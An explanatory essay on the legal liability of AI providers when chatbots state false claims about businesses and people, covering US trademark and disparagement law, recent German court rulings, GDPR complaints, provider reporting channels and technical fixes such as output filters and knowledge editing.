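A false statement can cost a business sales without damaging its reputation, as Google's error about Feature Upvote's API could have done. Product disparagement, also called trade libel, covers false statements about goods and services, so it fits such errors better than defamation does.

It is also harder to prove, because most states require even a small private company to show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded its truth. *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984) concerned a magazine review that said instruments heard through a pair of Bose loudspeakers seemed to wander "about the room", when the reviewers had heard them move along the wall between the speakers. The Supreme Court found that even if this description was inaccurate, Bose had not proved actual malice.

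The plaintiff must also prove "special damages", meaning a specific financial loss that the false statement caused. The best evidence is a list of customers who say they left because of the statement, as with the contracts in Wolf River's complaint. When the statement reached a wide audience, some courts accept a general fall in sales if the plaintiff can rule out other explanations.

The roofing firm in the earlier worked example would struggle to do this. The false claim put off 16 potential customers in a year, but enquiries would have to fall by about 40 before the drop stood out clearly from ordinary variation. Even then, the firm would need to show that the chatbot caused the drop. A software company that asks every lost customer for a reason has a better chance.

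### Articles and recommendations that never existed

A publisher may also have a trademark claim when a chatbot attributes invented words to it. Trademark law protects the names and logos that customers use to identify the source of a product or service. A publisher can claim infringement if the false attribution is likely to make readers think the publisher produced the text. The owner of a nationally famous name can also claim dilution, which covers uses that make the name less distinctive or damage its reputation, even if nobody is confused.

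The *New York Times*'s December 2023 lawsuit against Microsoft and OpenAI is mainly about copyright, but it included a dilution claim. The newspaper alleged that one OpenAI model had cited a nonexistent *Times* article linking orange juice to a form of cancer. It also alleged that a model had falsely attributed product recommendations to Wirecutter, the newspaper's review service. A false recommendation can mislead shoppers and make a reviewer look careless or corrupt, even if it contains no criticism of anyone.

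In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss similar dilution claims in a related case by the *New York Daily News* and other newspapers. The defendants had disputed whether the newspapers' names were famous enough to qualify. The ruling did not decide whether any dilution had occurred.

A group of publishers including Condé Nast, *The Atlantic* and *The Guardian* sued Cohere, a Canadian AI company, under copyright and trademark law in February 2025. They alleged that its model put their names on articles it had made up. In one alleged example, a request for a *Guardian* article about survivors of the October 2023 attack on the Nova music festival in Israel produced text that mixed in details of a 2020 mass shooting in Nova Scotia. Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss the trademark claims in November 2025, again without deciding whether the publishers would win.

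Trademark claims avoid several obstacles to defamation claims. The publisher doesn't have to prove actual malice to show infringement, and Section 230 expressly exempts intellectual property law. A provider can still argue that it used a name only to refer to the name's owner, which trademark law often allows. That argument is strong when a chatbot accurately reports what *The Guardian* published, but much weaker when it attributes a nonexistent article to the newspaper.

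Only the owner of the misused name can bring these claims. If a chatbot invents a harsh restaurant review and attributes it to a newspaper, the newspaper may have a trademark claim, but the restaurant would still have to prove defamation or product disparagement. The roofing firm is in the same position as the restaurant, because the chatbot used the firm's name to identify the right business but made false claims about it.

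## How have courts outside the United States ruled?

German courts have ordered providers to stop repeating false AI statements about third parties at least three times, in Hamburg in September 2025, Munich in May 2026 and Aachen that autumn. All three orders are interim, meaning the courts issued them quickly on limited evidence, and none awards damages. But the claimants did not have to prove actual malice or even negligence, and in Munich it was largely up to Google to show that the accusations were true.

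### When an intermediary answers for the content

German law lets a company demand that others stop infringing its "corporate personality right", which protects its business reputation. Whoever is responsible for the infringement is a *Störer*, or wrongdoer, even if they took every care. To claim damages, the company must also prove fault.

A direct wrongdoer causes the infringement, as a newspaper does when it prints a false story. An indirect wrongdoer helps someone else cause it, as a search engine does when it links to the story. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled that a search engine has to act only after it receives specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance. The court reasoned that people could not make sensible use of the internet without search engines, and that nobody could reasonably expect operators to check every page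 in advance.

Few false claims about small firms are obvious at first glance. If the roofing firm complained about a web page describing the invented 2022 lawsuit, a search engine company could fairly reply that it could not know whether anyone had sued the firm. The company could then keep linking to the page, but the page's author would have to remove the claim.

An intermediary becomes a direct wrongdoer if it adopts someone else's content as its own (*Zu-eigen-Machen*). Courts ask whether a reasonable average user, considering all the circumstances, would think the intermediary had taken responsibility for the content. They are supposed to be cautious about finding adoption. A review site that merely displays a customer's complaint hasn't adopted it, but a site that rewrites the complaint on its own initiative may have.

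### The Munich judgment

Munich's Regional Court I applied these rules to AI Overviews in case 26 O 869/26 (LG München I, 2026). The claimants were a publishing house with 12 imprints and a subsidiary that publishes under the name GeraMond. The publishing house sells books and magazines through an online shop called Verlagshaus24.

On January 20, 2026, somebody searched Google for "Verlagshaus24" and the German word for "scam", a search that Google's autocomplete suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the publishers as known for dubious business practices. It listed supposed features of the scam, such as subscription traps and name changes, and told readers not to pay unjustified demands. Six days later, another search produced an overview that also accused Verlagshaus24 of sending unexpected bills after phone calls.

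Google's AI had apparently confused the publishers with other companies, including one whose name also ended in "24". Both overviews cited a law firm's article that warned about another business and did not mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on February 2. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they then used. On February 10 the search still returned a similar text. On February 24 Google asked for more information. Later overviews instead included a warning not to confuse Verlagshaus24 with the dubious company.

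Google argued that it was at most an indirect wrongdoer, because its AI only summarised what other websites had published. It also argued that the complaints did not reveal an obvious violation, since Google couldn't know whether the publishers had ties to the other companies. And it submitted online reviews in which real customers complained about undelivered subscriptions and poor service.

#### Why the court treated the text as Google's own

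The judges put most weight on the claims that were missing from the linked pages, none of which connected the publishers with the other companies. The form of the overview also counted against Google, because it went well beyond a list of links. It answered the user's question with "Yes", arranged the supposed evidence under its own headings and ended with advice. The court attributed the result to Google because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

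The court found that the reasons behind the 2018 ruling did not apply. AI Overviews may be convenient, but they are not essential because people can find their way around the internet with links alone. Google could also check an overview against its source pages without contacting their authors. A 2013 ruling that limited liability for autocomplete did not help Google either, because AI Overviews answer questions rather than suggest them.

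At the hearing, Google argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can follow the links to check. The court compared these users to people who read only the front page of a newspaper. Under German law, a newspaper can be liable for a front-page statement that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside would correct the reader's impression. The judges found that the overview also made sense by itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. They added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link. The court's view of users is more realistic than the one Google has put forward in American courts.

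The court also saw a gap in legal protection. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked websites, because those owners had not made the false statements. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, nobody would be liable for a false claim that took some investigation to disprove. The invented Tessmore Roofing would have no website owner to sue either, since every source behind the accusation was accurate. The argument is weaker when an overview repeats a false claim from a website, because the victim can then at least try to sue the website's owner.

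The judgment is less clear about whether a provider is liable before anybody complains. A direct wrongdoer normally is, and the court refused to give Google the protection that search engines and hosting services have until they receive a notice. But it also wrote that one might consider requiring a check only after a notice. It did not have to decide the question because the publishers had complained twice. The court rejected the idea that Google has to act only on obvious violations.

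The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) argues that this last point may matter more to search companies than whose statement an overview is. That is plausible, because most businesses will complain before they pay for a lawsuit. They need a rule that obliges the provider to investigate.

#### Who had to prove what

An American plaintiff usually has to prove that a damaging statement is false. The Munich court instead required Google to show that the most damaging factual claims were true, such as the claims that Verlagshaus24 kept demanding money from customers who had already paid and that it ignored their letters. Google pointed to the reviews, but the court held that reviews by unknown users did not establish the facts. Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked them.

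The claim that the publishers were "known for" dubious practices was more difficult because the court classed it as an opinion, and German constitutional law protects even unreasonable opinions. Google still lost on this point because the opinion rested mainly on the false link to the other companies. The judges also gave Google's freedom of expression less weight than usual, since the opinion came from an algorithm and did not reflect anyone's conviction.

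The publishers lost on two points. They wanted to ban the claim that they worked with a certain debt-collection agency, but the court did not consider the claim damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google, and the publishers' sworn statement did not address it. The roofing firm could have the same problem with a false claim about its prices or services.

The publishers also objected to the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. The court found that neither overview contained this claim and that readers could at most infer it. This is puzzling because the first overview, which the judgment reproduces, ends with a warning about a known scheme that sells subscriptions in a dubious way and collects debts. The judges may have thought the warning described the scheme and not the publishers, but they didn't explain this.

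Google must pay 80 percent of the court fees and each publisher 10 percent. If Google repeats the banned statements, it faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court rejected Google's argument that an order was unnecessary because the overviews had changed, since Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty for any repetition and could not rule out repeating the statements. The court also refused to limit the order to Germany.

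Google said it would appeal, according to Deutsche Welle's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*. In July 2026, the *Germany* entry on the case in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology regulation still listed the order as in force and showed no later event. An appeal would go to Munich's Higher Regional Court and end there, because German law does not allow further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice in interim proceedings. The publishers or Google would have to pursue an ordinary lawsuit to get a ruling from that court.

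### Does the Berlin ruling contradict Munich's?

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected an application against the same Google product. LG Berlin II (2026), case 52 O 62/26, concerned "scent twins", cheap perfumes that imitate famous ones. When users asked for a particular brand's scent twins, Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode listed imitations and linked to the sellers. A perfume company asked the court to stop Google from using its brand names in this way.

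The company's first claim was for trademark infringement. Under EU law, a business infringes a trademark only if it uses the name in its own commercial communication. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that Google does not use a brand name in this way when it lets advertisers pay to appear in searches for a rival's brand. It ruled in 2022 that an online marketplace may be using the name in this way if users could think the marketplace itself is selling the goods. The Berlin judges thought it far-fetched that users would connect Google's search service with the perfumes in its answers.

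The second claim, for unfair competition, failed because Google and the perfume company are not competitors. Google received no payment for the links in the AI text, and the court considered any extra sales for the imitators a side effect.

| | Munich | Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Two publishers | A perfume company |
| Disputed content | Accusations of fraud and a false link to other companies | Brand names next to imitations |
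| Support in the linked pages | None for the link to the other companies | Websites that compared the perfumes |
| Legal basis | Corporate personality right | Trademark and unfair competition law |
| Role of the complaint to Google | The court relied on it | The company said its claim did not depend on Google's response |
| Result | Mostly granted | Rejected |

The two rulings are compatible. Nobody in the Berlin case claimed that Google's AI had invented a fact about the perfume company, and a court can find that Google did not use a trademark without deciding who is responsible for a false accusation.

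The two courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile. The Berlin judges found that users do not expect Google to create content and see an AI Overview as a new format for search results. They also found that Google does not steer the content, which depends only on what other people have published. The Munich judges found that Google alone influences the algorithms and that its AI produces new statements. Both courts were describing how the same product works and how an average user sees it, and those facts don't change with the area of law.

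The Munich court seems to have the better argument when the AI invents a claim. If no website connects the publishers with a dubious company, the connection can't depend only on what websites have published. A Berlin judge could therefore hold Google liable for a claim its AI invented and still stand by the perfume ruling.

The Munich and Berlin rulings conflict on overviews that accurately summarise a false or doubtful page. Some of the complaints about Verlagshaus24, for example that it was hard to reach, may have come from customer reviews. The Munich court held that Google had adopted even these claims as its own, because its AI had reworded them. Under the Berlin court's reasoning, Google would probably have been only an intermediary for them. The law firm SKW Schwarz concludes that the threshold for adoption is fairly low, at least where the AI adds its own content or recommendations.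 It remains disputed whether rewording alone is enough.

Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach, arguing that AI search depends on outside information and that treating every answer as the provider's own could lead to excessive caution. The concern is reasonable, because caution can also hide true complaints. Grünecker also cites an EU code of practice that calls for transparency and risk management from AI companies but does not treat every output as their own statement. The code is weaker support because it isn't binding, and a company can have a duty to be transparent and also be liable for what it publishes.

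### Hamburg, Aachen and Frankfurt

Eight months before the Munich ruling, Hamburg's Regional Court had reached much the same result with far less argument. On August 6, 2025, Grok replied to a user on X with a list of German institutions that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. One was the campaign group Campact, which Grok said got a high share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.

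In LG Hamburg (2025), case 324 O 461/25, the court banned Grok's operator, xAI, from repeating the claim, in an order issued on September 23 without a hearing. xAI had been free to respond but offered no evidence that the claim was true, so the court treated it as false. The judges saw no reason for users to discount a statement because an AI had written it, since Grok described its statements as based on facts. They held that xAI had adopted the statement by presenting it on Grok's account.

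The order is a weak precedent because the court explained adoption in only two sentences and nobody argued the other side. Grok's answer was also a public post on an account xAI runs, which is closer to ordinary publishing than an answer in a private conversation. It is unclear whether the order became final, and no later Hamburg ruling in the case appears to have been published.

Campact could sue in Germany even though xAI is a foreign company. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* explains that the court accepted the case because the post was in German, addressed German users and concerned a German association. The court did not rely on the fact that people in Germany can use X. A small firm that had to sue in California or Dublin would often give up.

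The Aachen order concerned a doctor who had been a senior physician and professor at a university hospital. On August 28, 2026, a colleague told him what Google's AI Mode returned for his name and the German word for being released from one's duties. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that the answer attributed to him a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits that concerned another former professor. The doctor explained the mistake to Google the same day, and Google replied that it would take no action. Google still took no action after a lawyer's letter on September 15.

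The Aachen court then held Google responsible as a *Störer*. Google could perhaps have lost even as an indirect wrongdoer, because it had received two complaints, and a claim about a criminal conviction is easier to verify than a vague accusation. The order therefore does little to settle the disagreement between Munich and Berlin, but it shows that a victim may need to go to court even after making a prompt and specific complaint.

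In September 2025 a Frankfurt court dismissed a surgeon's lawsuit over an AI Overview because the overview was not false, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. The court did accept that an incorrect overview could in principle unlawfully obstruct a business under competition law.

In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno sees these rulings as converging on the principle that a company is responsible for what its AI system tells the public. He cites Munich, Hamburg, Frankfurt and the Hamm decision against the cosmetic-treatment company Aesthetify. There is a trend, but it is weaker than his list suggests. The list omits Berlin, xAI did not contest the facts in Hamburg, the Frankfurt claimant lost, and Aesthetify had put the chatbot on its own website to advertise its services.

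The Hamm case is the most likely to reach the Federal Court of Justice, because it was not an interim proceeding and the Hamm court allowed an appeal. The Federal Court of Justice could decide it under consumer-protection rules without considering what a provider owes to a third party.

### Data protection law

People in the European Union, unlike companies, can also use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. A person can demand a correction and, in some circumstances, erasure. If the organisation refuses, the person can go to court or complain to a national regulator, which can order changes and impose fines. The false statement doesn't have to damage anyone's reputation, so even a wrong date of birth can be enough.

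The privacy group noyb relied on these rules in March 2025, when it filed a complaint against OpenAI with Norway's data protection authority. Norway is not in the EU but applies the GDPR. The complaint concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen who had asked ChatGPT who he was. ChatGPT replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and was serving a 21-year prison sentence. None of this was true, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, which would have made it more convincing to someone who knew him.

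noyb argued that a general warning about mistakes does not satisfy the duty of accuracy. It asked the regulator to fine OpenAI and to order it to delete the false output and adjust the model. By then ChatGPT could search the web and no longer described Holmen as a murderer, but noyb objected that the false information might still be in the model.

That objection raises the question of whether a language model stores personal data, and regulators have answered it differently. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that it does not, so a person's rights apply to what a chatbot writes and not to the model's internal numbers. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded later that year that the answer depends on the model. Under either view, a false statement about a named person in a chatbot's answer is personal data.

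Companies cannot use these rights. In the Munich case, Google pointed out that the publishers were not natural persons, and the court agreed that the GDPR did not apply. A self-employed roofer could probably rely on the GDPR, since information about the business is also information about the roofer. A roofing firm that is a limited company could not, although its owner could object to a false statement that named the owner.

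### Canada, Ireland and China

Canada still appears to have no ruling on whether an AI provider is liable to a third party. The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac's lawsuit against Google might have produced one, but he withdrew it. The Air Canada decision concerned a company's liability for its own chatbot.

In Ireland, the broadcaster Dave Fanning sued Microsoft and a news website after Microsoft's MSN portal carried an article about an unnamed broadcaster's trial for sexual misconduct, illustrated with a photograph of Fanning. The case may test a company's responsibility for automatically selected news, but the dispute is about the photograph, not a statement a chatbot wrote.

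In a ruling that became public in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China rejected a user's claim over false information a chatbot had given him about a university. When he challenged it, the chatbot offered to pay compensation if the information was wrong. The court held that this promise did not bind the provider, that the provider was liable only if it was at fault, and that it had taken reasonable care. If Chinese courts apply the same standard to third parties, a misdescribed business will have to show what the provider did wrong, which the publishers in Munich did not have to do.

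## What happens after an error is reported?

A false claim removed after a complaint may soon return. In 2024 the German journalist Martin Bernklau typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot, which falsely claimed that he was a convicted child abuser who had escaped from a psychiatric hospital. Bernklau had covered such cases in the Tübingen courts for decades, and he suspects that the chatbot attributed those crimes to him. Microsoft removed the claims, but they returned within days, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered*.

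### Recording an answer that changes

A third party that finds a false claim needs to record it, because the provider may get a different answer to the same question. Suppose a chatbot mentions the roofing firm's invented lawsuit in 30 percent of its answers. A provider employee who asks once has a 70 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong, and one who asks three times still has a 34 percent chance. The owner should save the exact question, the whole answer, its links, the date and the name of the model, then repeat the question in several new conversations to see how often the claim comes up.

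Providers collect different evidence. Feedback on an AI Overview automatically includes the latest query and its results, according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. Anthropic suggests sending screenshots, the prompt or the web addresses the answer cited. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* asks for links to the specific chats. A roofer who has only a customer's screenshot of a false accusation may first have to get ChatGPT to repeat it in order to have a chat to link to.

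### Where to complain

Google's reporting process depends on the product. Anyone who sees a false AI Overview can click the thumbs-down button and then "Report a problem". Feedback on the Gemini chatbot requires a Google account, but each response also has a "Report legal issue" option under it, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. Google lists defamation among the common grounds for a legal request. If content breaks a local law, Google usually removes it only in that country.

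A report under Google's product policies does not count as legal notice, according to a copy of Google's legal form on an outside website. A firm that only clicks the thumbs-down button may later struggle to prove that Google knew about the error. The Munich publishers did send a lawyer's letter, but Google directed them to a form.

People without a ChatGPT account can ask OpenAI to remove personal information, but they must prove their identity, and OpenAI says it "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". The process therefore suits someone with a court judgment better than someone trying to prove that a lawsuit never happened. It covers only information about individuals, so a company would have to use the general reporting form. In *Report Content*, OpenAI promises to confirm that it received a report, but not to tell the sender the outcome.

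Anthropic also lets members of the public report Claude's answers, according to its *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*. People without an account can ask Anthropic to correct inaccurate personal data. Anthropic promises a "reasonable effort" but warns that a correction may be impossible because language models are complex. Where the GDPR applies, Anthropic will respond within a month, or within three months if the request is complex.

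Microsoft's *How to report a concern or contact Bing* offers a feedback link for factual errors and a separate service, Bing Places, where businesses can correct their details, but neither is specific to Copilot. In January 2026 Harwood complained on a Microsoft forum that Copilot's answer in Bing described a house as "off-market" while it was for sale. Nobody in Microsoft's support chat had been able to help.

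Users of xAI's Grok can click a flag icon to report inaccurate content, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. An xAI policy archived by ConductAtlas promises reasonable efforts to correct false personal information. By comparison, xAI's *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026) describes a dedicated removal process open to anyone affected. A similar process for false accusations would help people and businesses that have never used Grok.

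Third parties may have to find out for themselves whether a complaint worked. In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent OpenAI 20 separate reports about self-harm and eating-disorder content, using an account for a fictional 13-year-old. The group's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* found that OpenAI answered one within two weeks and did not indicate which report it was answering. The test did not cover false claims about businesses, but it gives a business little reason to expect a prompt reply. Regulators can be slow too. The complaint noyb filed for Arve Hjalmar Holmen in March 2025 was still pending ten months later, and Ireland's regulator was by then leading the case.

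### Blocking the false claim

The quickest fix for a search summary is to stop showing it for the query in the complaint. Google withdrew AI Overviews for some medical queries, according to ContentGrip's *Google removes AI Overviews on medical queries*, but the *Guardian* found in January 2026 that slightly different wordings of those queries still produced summaries. Likewise, blocking the summary for "Tessmore Roofing lawsuit" would not stop one from appearing when a customer types "is Tessmore any good".

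An output filter is a second program that checks the chatbot's draft answer, rather than the user's question, for the reported claim, such as any statement that Tessmore Roofing of Ashby settled with customers. If it finds a match, it deletes the sentence or makes the model write a new answer. This removes much less than blocking every mention of the firm's name. But a filter that searches for the word "settled" will miss "paid off angry customers", and one that matches meaning more loosely may delete a true statement that no such settlement occurred.

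In an earlier noyb complaint, a public figure had asked OpenAI to correct or delete a false personal detail. OpenAI refused, according to The Decoder, although it could block requests that included the person's name. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated in August 2026, still makes corrections subject to "the technical capabilities of our models".

### Supplying the correct fact

A provider can also add a correction to the prompt whenever a user asks about the firm. The correction might state that Tessmore Roofing of Ashby is not Tessmore Exteriors of Corran, which settled with 31 customers in 2022. Because this addresses the cause of the mistake, it may also work for questions that weren't in the complaint. Aesthetify stopped its chatbot's false claims about its doctors by adding an instruction and a keyword filter. The method depends on the software recognising which firm the user means,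 and the model's answer can still contradict the correction.

If a bad web page caused the error, the provider can stop using that page. OpenAI says its Model Quality team may apply filters to keep ChatGPT from relying on unreliable sources. Such filters would help against a planted story, but they would not fix the Tessmore error, because the newspaper article was accurate. They also cannot change what the model learned in training.

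### Changing the model itself

Knowledge editing changes a few of the model's internal numbers to replace one fact with another. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced an influential method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It treats part of a middle layer as a lookup table, in which a list of numbers $k$ represents the name and a matrix $W$ converts it into an output $Wk$. To make the model give a new answer, the editor finds an output $v$ that produces it and replaces $W$ with

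$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^\top C^{-1}}{k^\top C^{-1}k}.$$

The matrix $C$ describes how inputs to this layer usually vary together. Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$, so the edit works for the original input. For another input, $k'$, the output changes by

$$r\,(v - Wk), \qquad r = \frac{k^\top C^{-1}k'}{k^\top C^{-1}k}.$$

The same formula explains why an edit can miss a paraphrase and also damage answers about another business. If a customer asks about "the roofer on Mill Lane" without naming Tessmore, $r$ may be close to zero, and the chatbot still gives the old answer. If $r$ is 0.6 for Tessmore Exteriors, a different firm, 60 percent of the change meant for Tessmore also applies to it.

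The method's developers reported that edits held for about 96 percent of paraphrases in one model. But they counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one, even if the model would not have written either. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested editing methods more realistically by letting models write their own answers. The methods succeeded 38.5 percent of the time, compared with about 96 percent in earlier evaluations, many of which had fed the model parts of the correct answer during the test. The methods also failed badly after 1,000 successive edits, a small number for a provider that receives complaints worldwide.

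Changing one fact in a language model should also change the facts that follow from it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 5,000 edits and found that editing methods often left the related facts unchanged. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked best. The experiments support that simpler approach, but they used older and mostly small models, so the exact figures may not hold for current chatbots.

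An invented lawsuit is hard to correct by editing the model, because the model may have no stored fact about it, only a tendency to guess when somebody asks. After an edit replaces the guess "2022", the model could still guess "2021".

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge instead of replacing it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning had supposedly removed. The models regained 88 percent of their original accuracy on other removed facts, which suggests that unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge. Later ordinary training could conceivably bring back a false claim too.

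Retraining lets a provider remove bad documents, add newer ones and teach the model to decline more questions about obscure firms. It is the most thorough remedy, but no provider will retrain a large model to fix an error about one roofing firm, so the firm has to wait for the next version. The new model may also make different mistakes, and a filter written for the old model's wording may not catch them.

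### Testing whether the claim comes back

According to SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), the Munich court recognised that switching off one AI answer does not end the risk of repetition. Testing a fix properly would mean asking the chatbot many versions of the question before and after the fix, including some that the people who wrote it have not seen. It would also mean checking whether the chatbot can still answer harmless questions about the firm and about others with similar names.

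| Questions | What the tester counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reported question, word for word | False claim | 40% | 0% |
| Unseen rewordings | False claim | 35% | 14% |
| Descriptions that don't name the firm | False claim | 20% | 18% |
| Other facts about the firm | Correct answer | 80% | 55% |
| Facts about a firm with a similar name | Correct answer | 80% | 70% |

A provider that checked only the first row would close the complaint. The false claim would still reach many customers, and the chatbot would have become worse at answering questions about both firms.

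By the $3/n$ rule for audits, a claim that never appears in 30 runs could still be in as many as 10 percent of answers, and lowering that limit to 1 percent takes 300 runs without the claim. The tester should repeat the test a week later and after every model update, since false claims that Bernklau had been convicted of crimes returned within days, and Keene alleges that the claim about his life sentence returned after a year.

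### Withdrawing a model

In autumn 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, found that a model from Gemma, Google's family of open models, falsely accused her of sexual misconduct. She published a letter to Google's chief executive, and within hours Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, according to Slashdot's *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint*. Google said Gemma was not meant for factual questions from consumers, and developers could still use it through an API, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025).

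In a second letter on November 21, Senator Marsha Blackburn objected that developers had already built the same model into hundreds of applications (quoted in Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability*, 2025). She is right that the withdrawal could not contain the model, because anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep running it, and Google cannot add a filter to those copies.

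She also argued that the error was avoidable, because Google's Gemini did not invent an accusation when asked the same question. One question is weak evidence, especially as Google's AI Overviews have falsely called other people criminals, but the comparison suggests that Google had better safeguards than the ones it used for Gemma. She demanded that Google shut its models down until it can control them. That would also remove every accurate answer they give, which is a large loss when narrower fixes might prevent the errors.

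### What a business can do itself

A business can start by correcting the records that chatbots read, such as its website, directory listings and entries in official registers. It can also ask other publishers to be clearer. In the Tessmore example, the newspaper could add the other firm's full name and town to its fourth paragraph, which would help every chatbot that retrieves the article.

The evidence that this works is mixed. Semrush credits Feature Upvote with getting Google's false answer about its API corrected, but one success reported on a marketing company's blog doesn't show how often such efforts work. In the Xarumei experiment, the company's own FAQ seemed to stop two ChatGPT models from repeating planted stories about it, but not Gemini or Perplexity. An official page is therefore worth publishing, but it can't guarantee a correction.

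Publicity can also change a chatbot's answers. After the German broadcaster SWR reported on Bernklau's case, Copilot began to describe him as the victim of false AI accusations. That is accurate, but anyone who looks him up now reads about child abuse before anything about his work. For the same reason, a roofer falsely said to have been sued for fraud might prefer to publish a page listing its licence and completed jobs rather than one denying the lawsuit.

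### Complaints that hide the truth

Dishonest businesses can use complaints to hide accurate criticism. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021) describes reputation-management firms that deceived courts to get orders for Google to remove content. Search Engine Roundtable reports that fraudulent copyright notices have removed genuine articles from Google's results, including some by the trade publication Press Gazette. Press Gazette could discover that its articles had vanished and object, but if a complaint makes a chatbot stop mentioning a real fraud settlement, the cheated customers may never know that anybody complained.

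Providers already penalise some abuse. Under Google's *Misuse Policy*, people who repeatedly file unfounded requests usually get a warning, then a six-month suspension that they can appeal. Agencies that file for many clients must verify the basis of every request. These rules deter bulk abuse but would probably not catch a fraudulent roofer who files one plausible complaint.

Publishing complaints lets outsiders look for abuse. Google's *Report content for legal reasons* explains that Google may send legal notices to Lumen, a research database at Harvard that removes contact details before publication. But a published complaint about an invented crime can spread the accusation. Google's *Circumvention, counterfeit, and court orders* warns that the published notice may include the complainant's name. Lumen could reduce this harm by hiding the names of private individuals from the public while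 letting researchers see them.

Providers can best protect true criticism by checking a disputed answer against its sources before removing anything. Grünecker advises providers to build systems that can trace answers to their sources and investigate substantiated complaints. If no source supports an accusation against the roofing firm, the provider can remove it without judging the owner's honesty. If a court record supports the accusation, it should stay unless the firm shows that the record is wrong, out of date or about somebody else.

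## Who should bear the cost?

When a chatbot falsely claims that a roofing firm has been sued, the law can leave the loss with the firm or make the chatbot's provider pay. Four rules are possible. The provider could owe nothing for software-generated text, owe damages only if it fails to act on a report of the error, owe damages if it designed or ran the system carelessly, or be strictly liable for every false and damaging statement, however careful it was. The best arguments are for combining a duty to act on complaints with liability for careless design, although neither helps a business much if it never discovers the error.

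### One false claim under four rules

Suppose the invented lawsuit costs the roofing firm $1,000 a month, as in the earlier example. The owner discovers it after six months and complains. If the provider acts on the complaint and takes a month to stop the claim, the firm loses $7,000. If the provider ignores the complaint, the claim lasts all year and the firm loses $12,000.

| Rule | Who pays for the first error | Who has a financial reason to prevent it | True but damaging statements |
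|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | The firm, up to $12,000 | The firm | Stay available |
| Liability after notice | The firm, $7,000 | The firm, until it complains | May disappear when somebody complains |
| Liability for careless design or operation | The provider, $7,000, if a reasonable check would have caught the error; otherwise the firm | Both | Mostly survive if they have good sources |
| Strict liability | The provider, $7,000 | The provider | Disappear unless the provider is almost certain of them |

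American defamation law already combines versions of the two middle rules, through negligence for private plaintiffs and actual malice for public figures.

### The case for no liability

Providers argue that errors are rare and unavoidable, and that they warn users about them. In the Starbuck case, Google relied in its motion on its disclaimers and on "the well-known evidence of LLM hallucination", as quoted by Mind Matters (2025), which is critical of Google.

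In *The First Stab Theory*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh sets out what may be the best argument for immunity. A chatbot's answer can be a useful first step in research, even if it is wrong. The law often protects people who report a mistaken suspicion to the police, because the police will investigate before they act. By the same reasoning, a homeowner who reads in a chatbot's answer that a roofer was sued should check the claim before rejecting the roofer.

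Volokh replies that users often stop at the first answer, especially when they have little at stake. A patient who reads that a doctor committed malpractice can choose another doctor, and enough of these decisions could ruin the practice. Legal protections for mistaken reports also tend to come with safeguards that the roofer lacks, such as penalties for deliberate lies or a hearing where the accused can respond.

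The fact that errors are rare is a weak defense for providers, because people check less as chatbots become more reliable. The James Madison Institute (2025), a think tank, suggests that users and competitors can reward or punish providers' choices, though it accepts that defamation law still matters. But users can't punish an error they never notice. Providers' best argument against strict liability is that no known method removes every error. This is a good argument, but it doesn't excuse a provider that skipped a cheap precaution.

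### Liability after notice

In *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* (The Volokh Conspiracy), part of a draft of his 2023 article, Volokh argues that an AI company acts knowingly or recklessly if it learns from a complaint that its chatbot's damaging claim is probably false and doesn't take reasonable steps to block it. The company can't predict which people its chatbot will defame, but it knows a quotation is probably false once somebody shows that it doesn't appear in the newspaper the chatbot named. Similarly, bookstores don't write the books they sell but can be liable once they learn that one contains a libel.

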